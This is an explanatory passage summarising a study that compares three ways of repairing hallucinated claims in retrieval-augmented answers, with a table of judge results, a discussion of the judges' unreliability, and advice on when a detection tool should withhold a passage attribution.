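In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to repair 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims, and the language model Qwen-2.5-32B judged 3,014 of them more likely unsupported than supported. The first repair deleted these claims. The second replaced them with text from the source where possible. The third had a model rewrite them, and used source text or deletion when the rewrite failed a check. Qwen-2.5-32B and two other prompted models then judged each whole answer.

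| | Untouched | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Judged hallucinated by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged hallucinated by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged hallucinated by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion lowered measured hallucination the most, but rewriting kept the most content. One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the part about prison. Rewriting kept that part, while deletion removed the whole claim.

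The ranking of the three repairs is more reliable than the percentages. The judges agreed poorly with one another, and before any repair they flagged between 74% and 98% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had judged free of hallucination. Deletion also has an advantage because a shorter answer gives a judge less to object to. Mulakkayala and colleagues make this point, but they didn't test deleting claims at random. In answers with a single unsupported claim, deleting a random 38% of claims would remove it 38% of the time.

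Retained text isn't necessarily useful either. In a restaurant description, the source-text repair replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint about the menu, which still counted as retained content. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the flagged answers that the annotators had passed. Of the claims selected for repair that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human labels, only 40% overlapped an annotated hallucination. No one rated the repaired answers for completeness or usefulness, so the study can't show which repair readers would prefer. Confirming that each claim is a hallucination before editing it would probably help more than choosing a better repair.

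### When not to show an attribution

A tool that shows the top-ranked passage for every flag will often highlight text that explains nothing. It shouldn't present a passage as the explanation if:

- the context supports the answer and the flag is wrong;
- deleting the passage changes the score no more than deleting random text of the same length;
- repeating the attribution puts a different passage at the top;
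- the claim is baseless, in which case "no retrieved passage mentions credit cards" is more useful than a highlight.

A tool's wording also has to match the test it ran. After deleting two sentences and re-scoring, it can report that the flag score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 without them. To report that the model confused the bridge with its toll booths, it needs results from newly generated answers, including the baseline and the control edit. Without those results, the tool should label the suspected cause as a guess or leave it out.
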